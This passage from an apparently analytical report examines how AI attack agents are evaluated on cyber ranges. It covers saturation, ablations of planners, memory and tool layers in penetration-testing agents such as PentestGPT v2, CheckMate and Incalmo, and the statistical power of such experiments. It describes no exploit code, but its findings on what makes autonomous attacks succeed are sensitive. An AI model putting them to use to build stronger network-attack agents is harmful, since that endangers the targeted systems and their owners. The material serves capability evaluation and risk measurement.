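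These figures also depend on the token budget. Increasing it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the estimated horizon for the leading models from about two hours to about 14. The longest task AISI described in May takes an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate appears to be an extrapolation.

A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean better chaining. The tasks used to calculate it are self-contained, and some take humans a long time because a single exploit is difficult. AISI leaves the ranges out of the calculation because it has only two.

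AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 single-skill tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. On the range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. One would expect this pattern if GLM-5.2 were worse at linking steps.

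The same result could also appear if the next step needed a skill that the 70 tasks don't cover. AISI says it can't tell from the range results whether a model lacks cyber skill or can't sustain a long plan, and it treats these results as weaker evidence because there are so few ranges. Testing GLM-5.2 from a prepared state just before the step where it stalls could help separate the two explanations.

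### Detecting uplift on a range that models nearly solve

By July 2026, The Last Ones was approaching saturation, the point at which the best systems score too close to the maximum for a benchmark to distinguish them. The strongest models averaged 28.5 of its 32 steps, so a better scaffold could add at most 3.5 steps to their average, compared with up to 16 for Opus 4.6.

The number of complete attacks has the same limit. Suppose a model completes seven of ten runs in its usual scaffold and all ten with extra memory. If the memory made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 21% of the time, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the memory helped. If the model completed only three of ten runs in its usual scaffold, a rise to ten would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

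The range also responds differently to the same improvement depending on how good the model already is. Take a chain of 32 equally hard, independent steps and a scaffold that prevents half of the failures at each step:

| Success per step, before and after | Complete attacks before | Complete attacks after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% → 90% | 0.1% | 3% | 3 points |
| 90% → 95% | 3% | 19% | 16 points |
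| 98% → 99% | 52% | 72% | 20 points |
| 99.8% → 99.9% | 94% | 97% | 3 points |

The scaffold does the same thing in every row, but judged by the gain alone, it would look nearly useless for the weakest and strongest models. An 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level would require about 90 runs with each scaffold in the third row and about 750 in the fourth. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85. At that price, the two experiments would cost about $15,000 and almost $130,000.

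Saturation can also distort comparisons between single skills and chains. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was much larger on the long scenarios than on single network-attack tasks, where Astra succeeded in 100% of attempts and Sol in 94%. Astra may have improved mainly at chaining, but the single tasks left room for a gain of only six points, too little to show a large improvement in the underlying skills.

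Testing a weaker model can avoid the ceiling, but the result may not carry over to stronger models, just as the result for the hint that Shao and colleagues tested did not. A smaller token budget also lowers scores, but it ends runs before the late steps, where information from early in the attack is most likely to matter.

Harder ranges avoid both problems. AISI expected in April that ranges without defences would stop separating the most capable models, and it plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. *AgentCyberRange* already has some defences, and GPT-5.5's score of 31.7% left plenty of room for improvement. However, it is too hard for the five weaker systems. They take over less than one machine per range on average, so they rarely get the chance to use a password from one machine on another, and the test could hardly show the value of extra memory.

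On a nearly solved range, the failed runs contain most of the remaining information. If a model averages 28.5 steps and completes six of ten runs, the other four must average

(285 − 6 × 32) / 4 ≈ 23 steps.

Researchers could test memory at the steps where the model still fails by restarting the agent where those runs stalled, with and without a record of its findings. This would cost much less than repeating whole attacks.

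## Experiments that add planning and memory to an agent one part at a time

An ablation can show which part of a scaffold helped by running the same model on the same targets with and without one component. A high score on a cyber range doesn't show this on its own. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a simple agent and added tools, a planner and a memory in turn. The complete system is PentestGPT v2, which later failed the unsolved cases in AgentCyberRange.

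The experiments used three benchmarks. The first is a set of 104 web tasks from the security company XBOW, which typically take one to three steps. The second has 13 practice machines that the agent must take over completely, from the first scan to administrator rights. The third is GOAD (Game of Active Directory), a public practice network of five Windows machines in several domains (groups of accounts and computers managed together). A successful attack on GOAD chains five to ten steps across machines.

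### Why 200 runs failed

Before building the new agent, Deng and colleagues tested five older ones and examined 200 of their failed runs, 40 per agent. Two researchers coded the failures independently and settled disagreements by discussion:

| Cause of failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
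| Committed too early to one route | 16% |
| Explored too much or too little before acting | 12% |
| Completed stages but failed to connect them | 12% |

Missing tools and knowledge account for 42% of the failures, and problems with planning and keeping track of information for the other 58%. Forgetting alone explains 18% (36 runs). Agents that failed to connect stages had also lost information between them, so better memory might have helped in up to 30% of the failed runs. In another 28%, the agent chose poorly which route to follow or when to stop exploring, and fixing those failures requires replanning.

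The causes of failure differ between short and long attacks. Missing tools and knowledge caused 68% of failures on the short web tasks, while planning errors and lost information caused 79% on GOAD, where the attacks are longer and target Windows networks. This is what one would expect if chaining were a separate skill, but the difference could also come from the change in target.

The overall split also depends on how many runs came from each benchmark. Web tasks make up about 88% of all the tasks. If they had also made up 88% of the 200 runs, missing tools and knowledge would have caused at least 0.88 × 0.68 ≈ 60% of the failures, well above the reported 42%. The sample must therefore contain a larger share of long attacks than the benchmarks do, so the 42% can't be taken as a general rate for attack agents.

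Deng and colleagues checked their categories by giving PentestGPT, the oldest of the five agents, the tool documentation it lacked. Its success rate on the web tasks rose from 27% to 38%, which they take as confirmation. But 73% of the tasks had failed before, so the documentation fixed only

11 / 73 ≈ 15%

of the failures, far fewer than 68%. Some runs may have got past a tool problem and then failed for another reason, and documentation can't fix every tool problem. Still, the category of a failure seems to be a poor guide to how much a fix will achieve.

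### Tools, then a planner, then memory

The ablation used GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode. The simplest version had a command line and a loop that dropped the oldest text when the context filled up. The researchers then added three components:

- The tool layer gives the model a fixed way to call 38 security tools, some ready-made combinations of them and a searchable library of documentation.
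- The planner keeps a tree of possible routes, estimates how difficult each one is, and decides whether to investigate further, attack or give up on a route.
- The memory stores machines, services, credentials, open sessions and vulnerabilities outside the context window, and shows the model the entries relevant to its current route.

| Version | Web tasks completed | Machines taken over, of 13 | GOAD machines taken over, of 5 |
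|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer made the largest single difference on the web tasks and none on GOAD, where the planner and the memory each added one machine. Deng and colleagues see this as support for their division of failures into two kinds. The web results fit that division less well. Missing tools and knowledge had supposedly caused most of the web failures, yet the planner and memory together added 17 points, more than the 14 from tools.

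The memory helped about as much on the web tasks, where it added 8 percentage points, as on the practice machines, where it added one machine in 13, or 7.7 points. If it works by preserving earlier findings, it should have helped more on the machines, because the full system typically made 87 model calls on a machine and 12 on a web task. An agent is unlikely to forget findings within 12 calls, so the memory probably helped with the web tasks in some other way.

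One possibility is that it gave the model less text to read. In a separate test, Deng and colleagues padded 50 instructions with realistic tool output. Accuracy was about 94% with the context window 40% full, 78% at 60% and 61% at 80%. Removing irrelevant text could therefore help even when the agent hasn't forgotten anything. But that test used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all much older than GPT-5.2.

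On GOAD, adding memory let the system take over one more of the five machines, a gain of 20 percentage points, which would fit the forgetting explanation. The complete system took over the same four machines in all three trials, so its total is unlikely to be luck. But GOAD is a single network where taking over one machine can open the way to another, so the five machines are not independent tests, and the result shows a benefit from memory only in that network. On the 13 practice machines, tools and memory each added one machine, but results varied by about one machine between trials, so both gains could be chance.

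### The combinations nobody tested

The three components allow eight combinations, and the ablation covers four. Deng and colleagues did not test the memory without the planner, or either one without the tool layer. If compromising the fourth GOAD machine requires both a stored password and a planner that returns to an abandoned route, the memory would get all the credit because the researchers added it after the planner.

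The memory uses the agent's position in the planner's tree to select what to show the model, so it can't work in the same form without the planner. It replaces a loop that discarded old text, and might have added less to a scaffold that already summarised its context. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) later found that extra memory improved neither of two other attack agents.

The case studies show that it is hard to credit a success to one component. On one machine, the original PentestGPT failed 47 times to crack a password. PentestGPT v2 stopped trying to crack it and found another way past the login. The planner prompted the change, the new approach came from the documentation library, which is part of the tool layer, and the memory stored the credentials needed afterwards.

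Across the 13 machines, PentestGPT v2 explored an average of 7.8 routes per machine, compared with 3.2 for its predecessor, PentestGPT. It switched routes after about 5 steps, compared with about 12, and made 2.6 successful switches per machine, compared with 0.4. These figures compare two whole systems with different tools, but they show that the newer agent replans more often and more successfully.

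Replanning can also make an agent give up too soon. The one practice machine that PentestGPT v2 failed to take over runs a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the service and began testing it, but the planner dropped this route after three failed attempts. The planner estimates difficulty partly from past failures, so it can't distinguish an unfamiliar problem from an unsolvable one.

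### Best-of-three scores hide reliability

The paper is inconsistent about whether its scores are means or best-of-three results. The caption of the main results table describes every figure as a mean over three trials, but the text describes the same 91% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the web tasks as the best of three and gives a mean of 89%. For GPT-5.2, the best of three is 85% and the mean is 83%. The last row of the ablation uses the 85%, so if the row above it is a mean, the memory adds 6 points on the web tasks, not 8.

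The difference between the two measures can be much larger. Bouchari and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GPT-5 on 30 tasks from the same XBOW collection. They began with a single agent, added an evaluator that reviews each proposed action and can send it back, and then added their planner, which plans only in advance. Each version attempted every task three times:

| Version | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times | Successful runs, of 90 | Average cost | Average time |
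|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 19 | 12 | 45 | $0.90 | 6 minutes |
| + evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | $0.64 | 13 minutes |
| + planner | 19 | 16 | 53 | $0.59 | 15 minutes |

Adding the evaluator and planner did not increase the number of tasks the agent solved in at least one attempt. The success rate across individual runs rose from 50% to 59%, but that is a difference of only eight runs, and chance could explain part of it. The additions also reduced the cost by about a third, although each run took nearly three times as long.

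Differences in reliability multiply along a chain, so a best-of-three score can miss the main benefit of a planner.

The planner also did not prevent every failure. It recognised the vulnerability in 23 of the 30 tasks, but the agent failed to carry out the attack in four of those. In the other seven tasks, the planner missed the vulnerability.

### Older scaffolds with newer models

Deng and colleagues argue that most earlier scaffolds compensated for temporary weaknesses of language models, such as small context windows and poor knowledge of security tools. They expect those benefits to fade as models improve, while the benefit of planning remains. Their evidence comes from running the older agents with successive models. The table gives the percentage of web tasks completed, with the reasoning mode switched on for the last three models:

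| Model | Weakest older agent | Strongest older agent | Gap | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 39 | 12 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 49 | 9 | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 61 | 11 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51 | 60 | 9 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45 | 54 | 9 | 79 |

The paper describes the gap as shrinking by over half between GPT-4o and GPT-5. That figure divides each gap by the weakest score, giving 12/27 ≈ 44% for GPT-4o and 9/40 ≈ 23% for GPT-5. In percentage points, the gap fell by only a quarter, from 12 to 9, and it didn't shrink consistently across later models.

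The paper also reports that, excluding Cochise, the gap between the best and worst of the other agents narrowed. These agents took over between four and six of the 13 machines with one model and seven or eight with the other. Cochise, which specialises in Windows networks, took over four with either model. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two machines to four.

The ablation provides better evidence that the older scaffolds now add little. GPT-5.2 with only a command line completed 54% of the web tasks and took over eight practice machines and two GOAD machines. With the same model, the four older scaffolds that Deng and colleagues retested completed 50% to 61% of the web tasks and took over seven to nine practice machines and one to two GOAD machines. Whether the scaffolds helped more with GPT-4o is unknown, because the researchers didn't test that model with only a command line.

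Peng and colleagues compared 13 open-source attack frameworks with two ordinary coding agents on XBOW tasks. With simple instructions, the coding agents scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the attack frameworks.

PentestGPT v2 clearly does better than the older agents, but this doesn't prove that the benefit of planning will last. Its lead includes the effect of its tool layer, and Deng and colleagues tested it with only three models of roughly the same generation. Their closest test of a stronger model was to turn on each model's reasoning mode. On the web tasks, this left the lead over PentestAgent at 24 points with GPT-5.2, raised it from 27 to 31 with Opus 4.5, and lowered it from 30 to 25 with Gemini 3 Pro. The gains therefore persist when the same model reasons more, but finding out whether they persist with a better model would require repeating the whole ablation with each new generation.

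The memory component may be especially likely to become unnecessary. Deng and colleagues treat limited context capacity as a temporary weakness and forgetting as a lasting one. But if newer models use long contexts more reliably, some of that forgetting should disappear without a separate memory.

### A classical planner in charge of an agent

CheckMate, which Wang and colleagues built for the study that introduced the eleven milestones, separates planning from the language model more strictly. A classical planner keeps track of the attack by recording the known facts about the target and listing the actions whose preconditions hold. A language model chooses one of these actions, an agent carries it out, and the planner adds the result to its facts.

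Unlike the older classical planners, CheckMate treats the result of an action as unknown until the action finishes, so its plans can include scanning. It also replans after every result. However, it does not use probabilities, and it relies on the language model's judgment where a POMDP would use a belief state.

Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on the same 120 targets as the earlier agents, a random sample from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable programs. CheckMate gained an interactive session on the target in 88% of its attempts. It improved on the success rate of the strongest existing system, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, by more than 20%.

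The researchers also tested how much of Claude Code's strength came from the scaffold and how much from the model. They ran Sonnet 4.5 in another agent, OpenInterpreter, and then ran Claude Code with o4-mini. Neither combination confirmed an exploitable weakness in any target. The scaffold and the model evidently depended on each other, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the success. Some failures occurred because the agents occasionally stopped and waited for a human to tell them what to do next. A scaffold that prevents such pauses can greatly improve results without improving the agent's plans.

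To compare efficiency, Wang and colleagues chose 20 tasks that both CheckMate and Claude Code could complete. CheckMate averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes per task, less than half of Claude Code's cost and time. CheckMate succeeded in all three attempts at every task, while Claude Code succeeded in all three on 75% of tasks. As in Bouchari and colleagues' experiment, the planner made success more consistent.

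In an ablation, the researchers tested whether simpler additions to Claude Code would have the same effect as CheckMate. One version could search descriptions of more than 14,000 specialised attack tools and modules. Another kept a structured plan file, which the agent updated after every command. The researchers ran these two versions, ordinary Claude Code and CheckMate on 20 tasks, three times each.

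All four methods succeeded at least once, so the test can't show that CheckMate's classical planner makes new attacks possible. CheckMate was the cheapest and fastest. The two simpler additions to Claude Code can also make it more efficient, but neither helped as much as the planner. The plan file is the more informative comparison for memory because it kept a record outside the conversation but left the model to decide what followed from it, while CheckMate's planner works out the available actions itself. CheckMate also comes with prepared commands for many tools, which neither simpler version had, so better planning may not be the only reason for its advantage.

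Extra information doesn't always help an agent. Peng and colleagues removed the document libraries from six attack frameworks, and three improved significantly. One framework's score rose from 42 to 57 and another's from 83 to 90, mainly because the libraries had returned material that didn't match the target and led the agents towards the wrong attack. The tool layer in PentestGPT v2 also includes a document library, but the layer's 14-point gain on the web tasks doesn't show whether the library raised or lowered the score.

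CheckMate's targets are mostly single programs, and Claude Code usually breaks into them eventually without the planner. The planner mainly helps it avoid unnecessary steps. In one example, CheckMate needed three steps and Claude Code needed 26.

### Incalmo on networks of up to 50 machines

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested a planning layer on much larger targets. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each, where an attacker must steal important files or gain full control of important machines. The language model chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry out the chosen task. Incalmo also keeps a record of everything discovered and an attack graph, and the model can consult both.

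With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo reached at least one target (an important file or machine) in 37 of the 40 networks. The same model with a command line and expert-written instructions did so in three. Both had five attempts per network and 75 minutes per attempt. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, so the difference doesn't depend on counting only the best run. Reaching one target is a modest standard, and Incalmo reached every target in only nine networks.

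Singer and colleagues then tested ten models on ten of the networks with parts of the system removed. Without the five broad tasks, no model succeeded on any network, even though the models could still consult the record and the attack graph and had 19 smaller actions similar to those the programs use. When the models had the broad tasks but no access to the record and the attack graph, each succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

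These results show how much the order of adding parts can matter. An experimenter who started with the smaller actions and then added the record and graph would have seen no successes, and might have concluded that stored information was useless. When the agent already had the broad tasks, the same addition led to success on one to five more networks out of ten. The experiment doesn't separate the record from the graph, so the benefit could come from memory, planning or both. It may also understate the value of the record and graph, because the programs that carried out the tasks could still use them.

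The broad tasks execute commands correctly and also simplify planning, because an agent choosing from five useful tasks has far fewer chances to take irrelevant actions. In the runs with only a command line, between 47% and 90% of the actions were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network.

In another experiment, Singer and colleagues came close to measuring the difference between single steps and chains. On three networks, they replaced the conventional programs with agents running Sonnet 3.5, each limited to ten interactions per task. The system still succeeded on all three networks when Sonnet 3.5 took over only the task of moving between machines, but it succeeded on none when Sonnet 3.5 took over all five tasks. A model can therefore do one step well enough for an otherwise reliable chain to succeed, yet fail when it has to do every step.

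The model also didn't always use the record it had access to. In many attempts, it stopped before obtaining everything, although it could have used the attack graph to find further routes. The three networks where Incalmo failed required scans from both outside and inside, and the model didn't seem to account for the possibility that a scan from a new position could reveal something new. This was a replanning failure, because the model had gained new access but didn't reconsider which actions were now worthwhile.

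Incalmo's gain is partly due to the researchers building some of its tools with these scenarios in mind. Anthropic, which worked on the project with Carnegie Mellon University, acknowledged this tailoring in a June 2025 summary of an earlier version. The networks also had no active defences. The difference between 37 and three networks therefore shows how much the layer helps on targets its tools can handle, and the gain on an unfamiliar network could be much smaller.

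Newer models need the layer less on some networks. Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with only standard tools. In its detailed comparison, Anthropic reports that without the toolkit the model succeeded in two of five attempts on a network modelled on the 2017 Equifax breach, and made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks. The model immediately recognised a well-known flaw in the Equifax network, so better knowledge of old vulnerabilities explains part of the improvement.

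The older Sonnet 3.5 never found the target machines on that network with only a command line, but it copied all 48 databases when it had the Incalmo toolkit. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan the attack and mainly lacked the technical knowledge to carry it out. Sonnet 4.5 had that knowledge, but in the attempt Anthropic describes, it is credited with copying only "2+" database files without the toolkit.

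## A controlled test of extra memory

If agents fail at long attacks because they lose earlier findings, a reliable record of those findings should help them. *Big Enough to Break Out*, published by University of Virginia researchers in September 2026, tested this directly. The researchers ran two attack agents with and without a record of the parts of the target already examined. Neither agent succeeded more often with the record, but both already succeeded every time without it on the targets used for this comparison.

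### Two agents and an optional record

Both agents are versions of PentestGPT. In the older version, a language model plans the attack, and a person runs the commands it proposes and returns the output without giving advice. The researchers ran this version on university computers with Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download. The newer version uses Claude Opus 4.8 and works without a person. Its planner chooses one task at a time, and a separate agent carries it out.

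The newer version already keeps every task and observation in a database. However, the planner starts each decision with an empty context and receives only a selection from the database, such as the six most recent observations and any earlier ones that a task depends on. If that selection leaves out an older finding, the planner may order the same scan again. To prevent this, the researchers had ordinary software copy each observation into notes that the planner can check before ordering more exploration.

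The older version already keeps a tree of attempted and remaining tasks, but its scaffold cuts the conversation to about forty messages, so early findings can disappear from the context. Here the model writes the added notes itself in an extra step after each round, and the scaffold automatically shows it those notes in the next round. In both versions, the notes start empty in every run.

The three targets are public practice machines. Metasploitable 2 has several separate flaws, and exploiting one can be enough. Bob and Tr0ll each require a chain, which the researchers divided into 14 steps using published walkthroughs. An agent got credit for a step only if the transcript contained direct evidence, such as a command's output. In the table, an arrow leads from the average without the record to the average with it. The times for the older version exclude the person's work.

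| Version and target | Solved without record | Solved with record | Decisions or rounds | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer, Metasploitable 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 → 3 | $0.82 → $0.79 | varied widely |
| Newer, Bob | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9.3 → 9.0 | $5.99 → $5.98 | 26.7 → 21.9 |
| Newer, Tr0ll | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9.0 → 6.3 | $3.60 → $3.04 | 21.3 → 19.5 |
| Older, Metasploitable 2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | no price | 1.7 → 4.8 per round |
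| Older, Bob | 0 of 1 | not tested | 32 | no price | 156 |
| Older, Tr0ll | 0 of 2 | not tested | 24.5 | no price | 68 |

The newer version completed all 14 steps in every run on Bob and Tr0ll. The older version completed 7 steps on Bob, and 9 and 7 in its two runs on Tr0ll.

The fall from 9.0 to 6.3 decisions on Tr0ll is the only result that clearly favours the record, and the researchers treat it as noise. Individual runs varied widely. On Bob, for example, runs without the record cost from $1.84 to $10.28. The planner also never repeated a search on Tr0ll in either condition, so the record had no repetition to prevent. Three runs per condition were also too few to show reliably whether the record helped. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those every run in one group is shorter than every run in the other. Even if every run with the record had been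 shorter than every run without it, a separation that complete would occur by chance 10% of the time.

The slowdown in the older version is more certain. Its reasoning time per round rose by a factor of 2.9, and all five runs with the record were slower than all five without it, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the extra step of writing notes. But the model used about as many tokens with the record as without it, which is surprising if it was writing much more. If the two sets of runs happened at different times, a busier university server could explain part of the delay.

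In the newer version, the planner wrote about 18% more text per decision on Metasploitable 2, with little effect on the price. An early design had a worse problem because the agent that carries out tasks could also consult the notes, and it sometimes spent its limited turns reading them. In one task, this left it one step short of administrator rights, so the researchers restricted the notes to the planner.

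### No repeated work to prevent

The newer version had its database throughout, so the experiment compared an agent that had a memory with the same agent plus extra access to it. The results therefore don't show that attack agents can do without memory. All 27 runs succeeded, so the measured success rate couldn't rise. The true rate may have been below 100%, because even an agent that succeeds 72% of the time would succeed in nine runs out of nine about 5% of the time. But a modest improvement wouldn't be detectable in so few runs.

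The problem the record was supposed to fix also never appeared. In the newer version, the planner never ordered two exploration tasks with the same objective. By a looser count, no run had more than four returns to the same part of a target, and each followed new evidence. The researchers conclude that no finding left the planner's view, which goes slightly beyond what they measured. Nine decisions can produce more than six observations, so some may have dropped out of view without the planner needing them again.

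On Bob, the planner consulted its notes in 16 of its 27 decisions, so neglect of the notes doesn't explain the result either. By contrast, *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that made no memory calls in 114 turns, even though it had four relevant notes and instructions to use its memory. When the scaffold inserted the notes into the context, agents began to look them up and update them. On other kinds of long tasks, *Remember When It Matters* (2026) found that keeping a memory bank helped but was not enough, and that the best design also controlled when to remind the agent.

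The Virginia record might have made a difference for the older version on Bob and Tr0ll, where the agent ran for many rounds and failed. But the researchers moved on to the newer version before trying the record there. They tested it only on Metasploitable 2, where the agent finished in two or three rounds on average and had almost no time to forget anything.

### Forgetting and failing to act

The researchers read the transcripts of the older version's three failures to find out what had gone wrong. On Bob, the agent could already run commands, but it spent about six rounds on variations of one method of gaining higher privileges and never found the credentials that would have taken it further. In the first Tr0ll run, it found the place that held a password, mistook other text for the password, and then spent about ten rounds guessing. In the second, it repeated scans and analysis for roughly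 two-thirds of the run as though it had never done them. It then found a location it needed, misunderstood what kind of location it was, and acted on that mistake until the run ended.

The researchers conclude that these runs failed because of how the agent chose and committed to a hypothesis, not because it lost evidence. That is convincing for the first Tr0ll run, where a note would probably have preserved the wrong password. It is only partly convincing for the second. Forgetting took up most of that run but wasn't the final cause of failure, so a better memory might have brought the agent to its last mistake sooner without preventing it. The researchers did not test the record on this target with the older version, the only setting in the study where clear forgetting occurred.

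The scaffold also removes old messages, so a finding in the transcript may no longer be in the model's context. To tell whether the agent lost a finding or failed to act on it, a researcher has to check what was in the context when the agent made its decision, or restart the run from that point with the finding restored.

The researchers also ran the newer version three times on Enigma, a longer practice target, with Claude Opus 5 and the record switched off. All three runs reached the 60-decision limit without gaining even a foothold. In each run, the planner ordered 24 to 26 tasks to catalogue the target and 27 to 32 to test it. Two of the final records contain no exploit attempts, and the third contains four. One run crashed, and restoring it removed an exploit task that the planner had selected. The planner returned to the same two parts of the target 20 to 25 times per run, but each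 time with a new objective and after new evidence.

This looks more like endless exploration than forgetting, and the researchers take it as further evidence of a planning problem. It is weaker evidence than the older version's three failures, because those transcripts contained information that pointed to a way forward. On Enigma, it is unclear whether the agent had found enough to attack at all, and there was no run with the record switched on for comparison.

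Other agents show both problems. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gave agents partial credit on capture-the-flag challenges, in which they have to retrieve a hidden string. The agents rarely stored intermediate results, and they redid many steps. They also repeated failed commands, gave up early, or gained access to a machine and searched for the string without first raising their privileges. Notes could reduce the repeated work, but an agent that doesn't try to raise its privileges needs a better plan.

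### Other tests of memory in security agents

Several other experiments have switched some form of memory on and off, but the word covers quite different things in them.

*APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) tested a short log of the commands the agent had tried and whether each had worked. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), several agents developing one exploit share a memory of observations and failed ideas. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) carries lessons over from earlier tasks, and its memory starts with material from security databases and human experts. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) kept the record in both conditions and varied whether the model saw all of it or only the relevant part.

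| Experiment | What the better-equipped agent had | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Log of commands and outcomes | 46 of 70 runs | 59 of 70 runs |
| *DoGNAVY-Exploit* | Shared memory within a task | 28 of 40 tasks | 30 of 40 tasks |
| *Co-RedTeam*, Cybench tasks | Lessons from other tasks | 50.0% | 59.1% |
| *Shell or Nothing* | Relevant selection from the record | 39 of 230 machines | 118 of 230 machines |

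Li and colleagues' result is the most useful comparison because they also used Metasploitable 2. They tested all four combinations of the log and a component that corrects invalid commands. The log added 13 successes with the corrector and 12 without it, so its benefit hardly depended on the corrector. If the runs were independent, a gap of 13 successes would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. PentestGPT v2's memory was never tested this way.

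Their agent had room to improve because it ran on GPT-4o, a much older model than those in the Virginia study. It also needed an added memory, because the software it is built on keeps nothing between model calls by default. The log leaves out the output of commands, so it contains a password only if the agent has already used that password in a command. The log probably helped mainly by stopping the agent from repeating its failures. In a smaller test with five runs per method, 17% of commands were duplicates with the log, 40% with the full conversation and 69% with summaries. The agent succeeded in five runs with the log, two with the full conversation and one with summaries.

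Li and colleagues also report that on one service the log shortened the final stage from an average of 52 rounds to 3. The 52-round average exceeds their stated limit of 30 rounds per stage, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

In *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, memory mostly saved time. Without it, the average time to success rose from two hours to three and a half and the cost rose by 22%, because the agents repeated earlier exploration and ran the same slow tools again. The difference of two solved tasks could easily be chance. If the runs are independent, the true effect on success could be anywhere from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 25. The agents also had eight hours per task, so many could still succeed despite the delay. Under a three-hour limit, the same delay might have prevented far more successes.

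The *Co-RedTeam* result provides little evidence about forgetting within an attack, since the system's memory supplies knowledge from outside the current task. He and colleagues recommend separate mechanisms for remembering within a task and for supplying outside knowledge. They also conclude that an agent can't safely omit memory, because no other component makes up for its absence. The success rates in the *DoGNAVY-Exploit* experiment don't support so strong a claim, although the extra time and cost do count in its favour.

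These differences can reconcile the Virginia result with the gain Deng and colleagues found when they added memory to PentestGPT v2. Their version without the memory discarded old text as the context filled, while the newer Virginia agent kept everything in its database. Their attacks on GOAD were also long, with a median of 234 model calls, and the agent still had machines left to take over. Memory should help more under those conditions. Outside security, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on interdependent tasks spread over several sessions, in which completion fell from over 80% to about 45% when a long context replaced an active memory.

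The Virginia and PentestGPT v2 experiments also differ in their models, targets and planners, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. An experiment could test it by giving the same agent the same extra notes under two scaffolds, one that discards old text and one that keeps a searchable database.

### The size of a decisive test

A decisive test needs a target that takes long enough to exploit that earlier findings drop out of the agent's context. Researchers can check this beforehand by running the agent without the extra memory and counting how often it repeats work. The agent should also succeed in about half of these runs, so that its score can rise or fall when the memory is added.

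The number of runs then depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that memory raises the success rate from p₁ to p₂, and let p̄ be the average of the two. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

runs. For a rise from 50% to 70%, this gives

n = [1.96 √0.48 + 0.84 √0.46]² / 0.04 ≈ 93

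or 186 runs in total. A rise to 90% would take only about 20 runs per condition, while a rise to 60% would take almost 390. The largest group in the Virginia study had five.

Researchers can afford an experiment of this size. The median run of PentestGPT v2 on GOAD cost $28.50, so 186 such runs would cost about $5,300. But it would be better to spread the runs over many targets and attack each one both with and without the memory.

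*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes an experiment by Chacko and colleagues in which written procedures made no significant difference on more than 120 capture-the-flag tasks. Scores differed by up to 8.9 percentage points (p = 0.71). The survey treats this as proof that such guidance adds less when the target already gives detailed feedback. But detecting a rise of 8.9 points from 50% would take about 490 runs per condition, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect.

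The Virginia researchers suggest running Enigma again with the record switched on. That target is long enough, but the agent never gained a foothold in its three failed attempts, so the test could have the opposite problem from the one on Bob and Tr0ll. If the planner rarely attempts an exploit, better access to its findings may not change the score, even if the agent would need those findings later. Starting the agent after the first foothold, with its own earlier observations in the database, would avoid this problem.

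The comparison also needs a control for the act of consulting the notes, which makes the planner reconsider before it orders more exploration. A third group of runs, with notes of the same length but no useful content, would show how much of any gain comes from reconsidering alone.

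## Changing the scaffold compared with adding attempts, steps or compute

A scaffold that adds notes, a planner or reminders usually changes the cost of a run. A fair test therefore gives the old and new agents the same budget, so the one that is cheaper to run can make more attempts or run for longer. An apparent improvement can disappear in that comparison if the new scaffold makes runs more expensive, or grow if it makes them cheaper.

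### Equal budgets and plain reruns

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs, and a planner raises this to 45% but doubles the cost. For the price of one run with the planner, the agent without it gets two attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.30)² = 0.51

so the extra attempt is the better purchase. In general, a scaffold that multiplies the cost by m has to raise the success rate from p to more than 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

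The planner still does better if the attacker can't reset the target, because then only the first attempt counts. It may also do better if the plain agent keeps succeeding on the same targets. In the extreme case, where the agent solves 30% of the targets every time and never solves the rest, a second attempt adds nothing. Testers therefore have to measure the plain agent's pass@k rather than calculate it from the average success rate.

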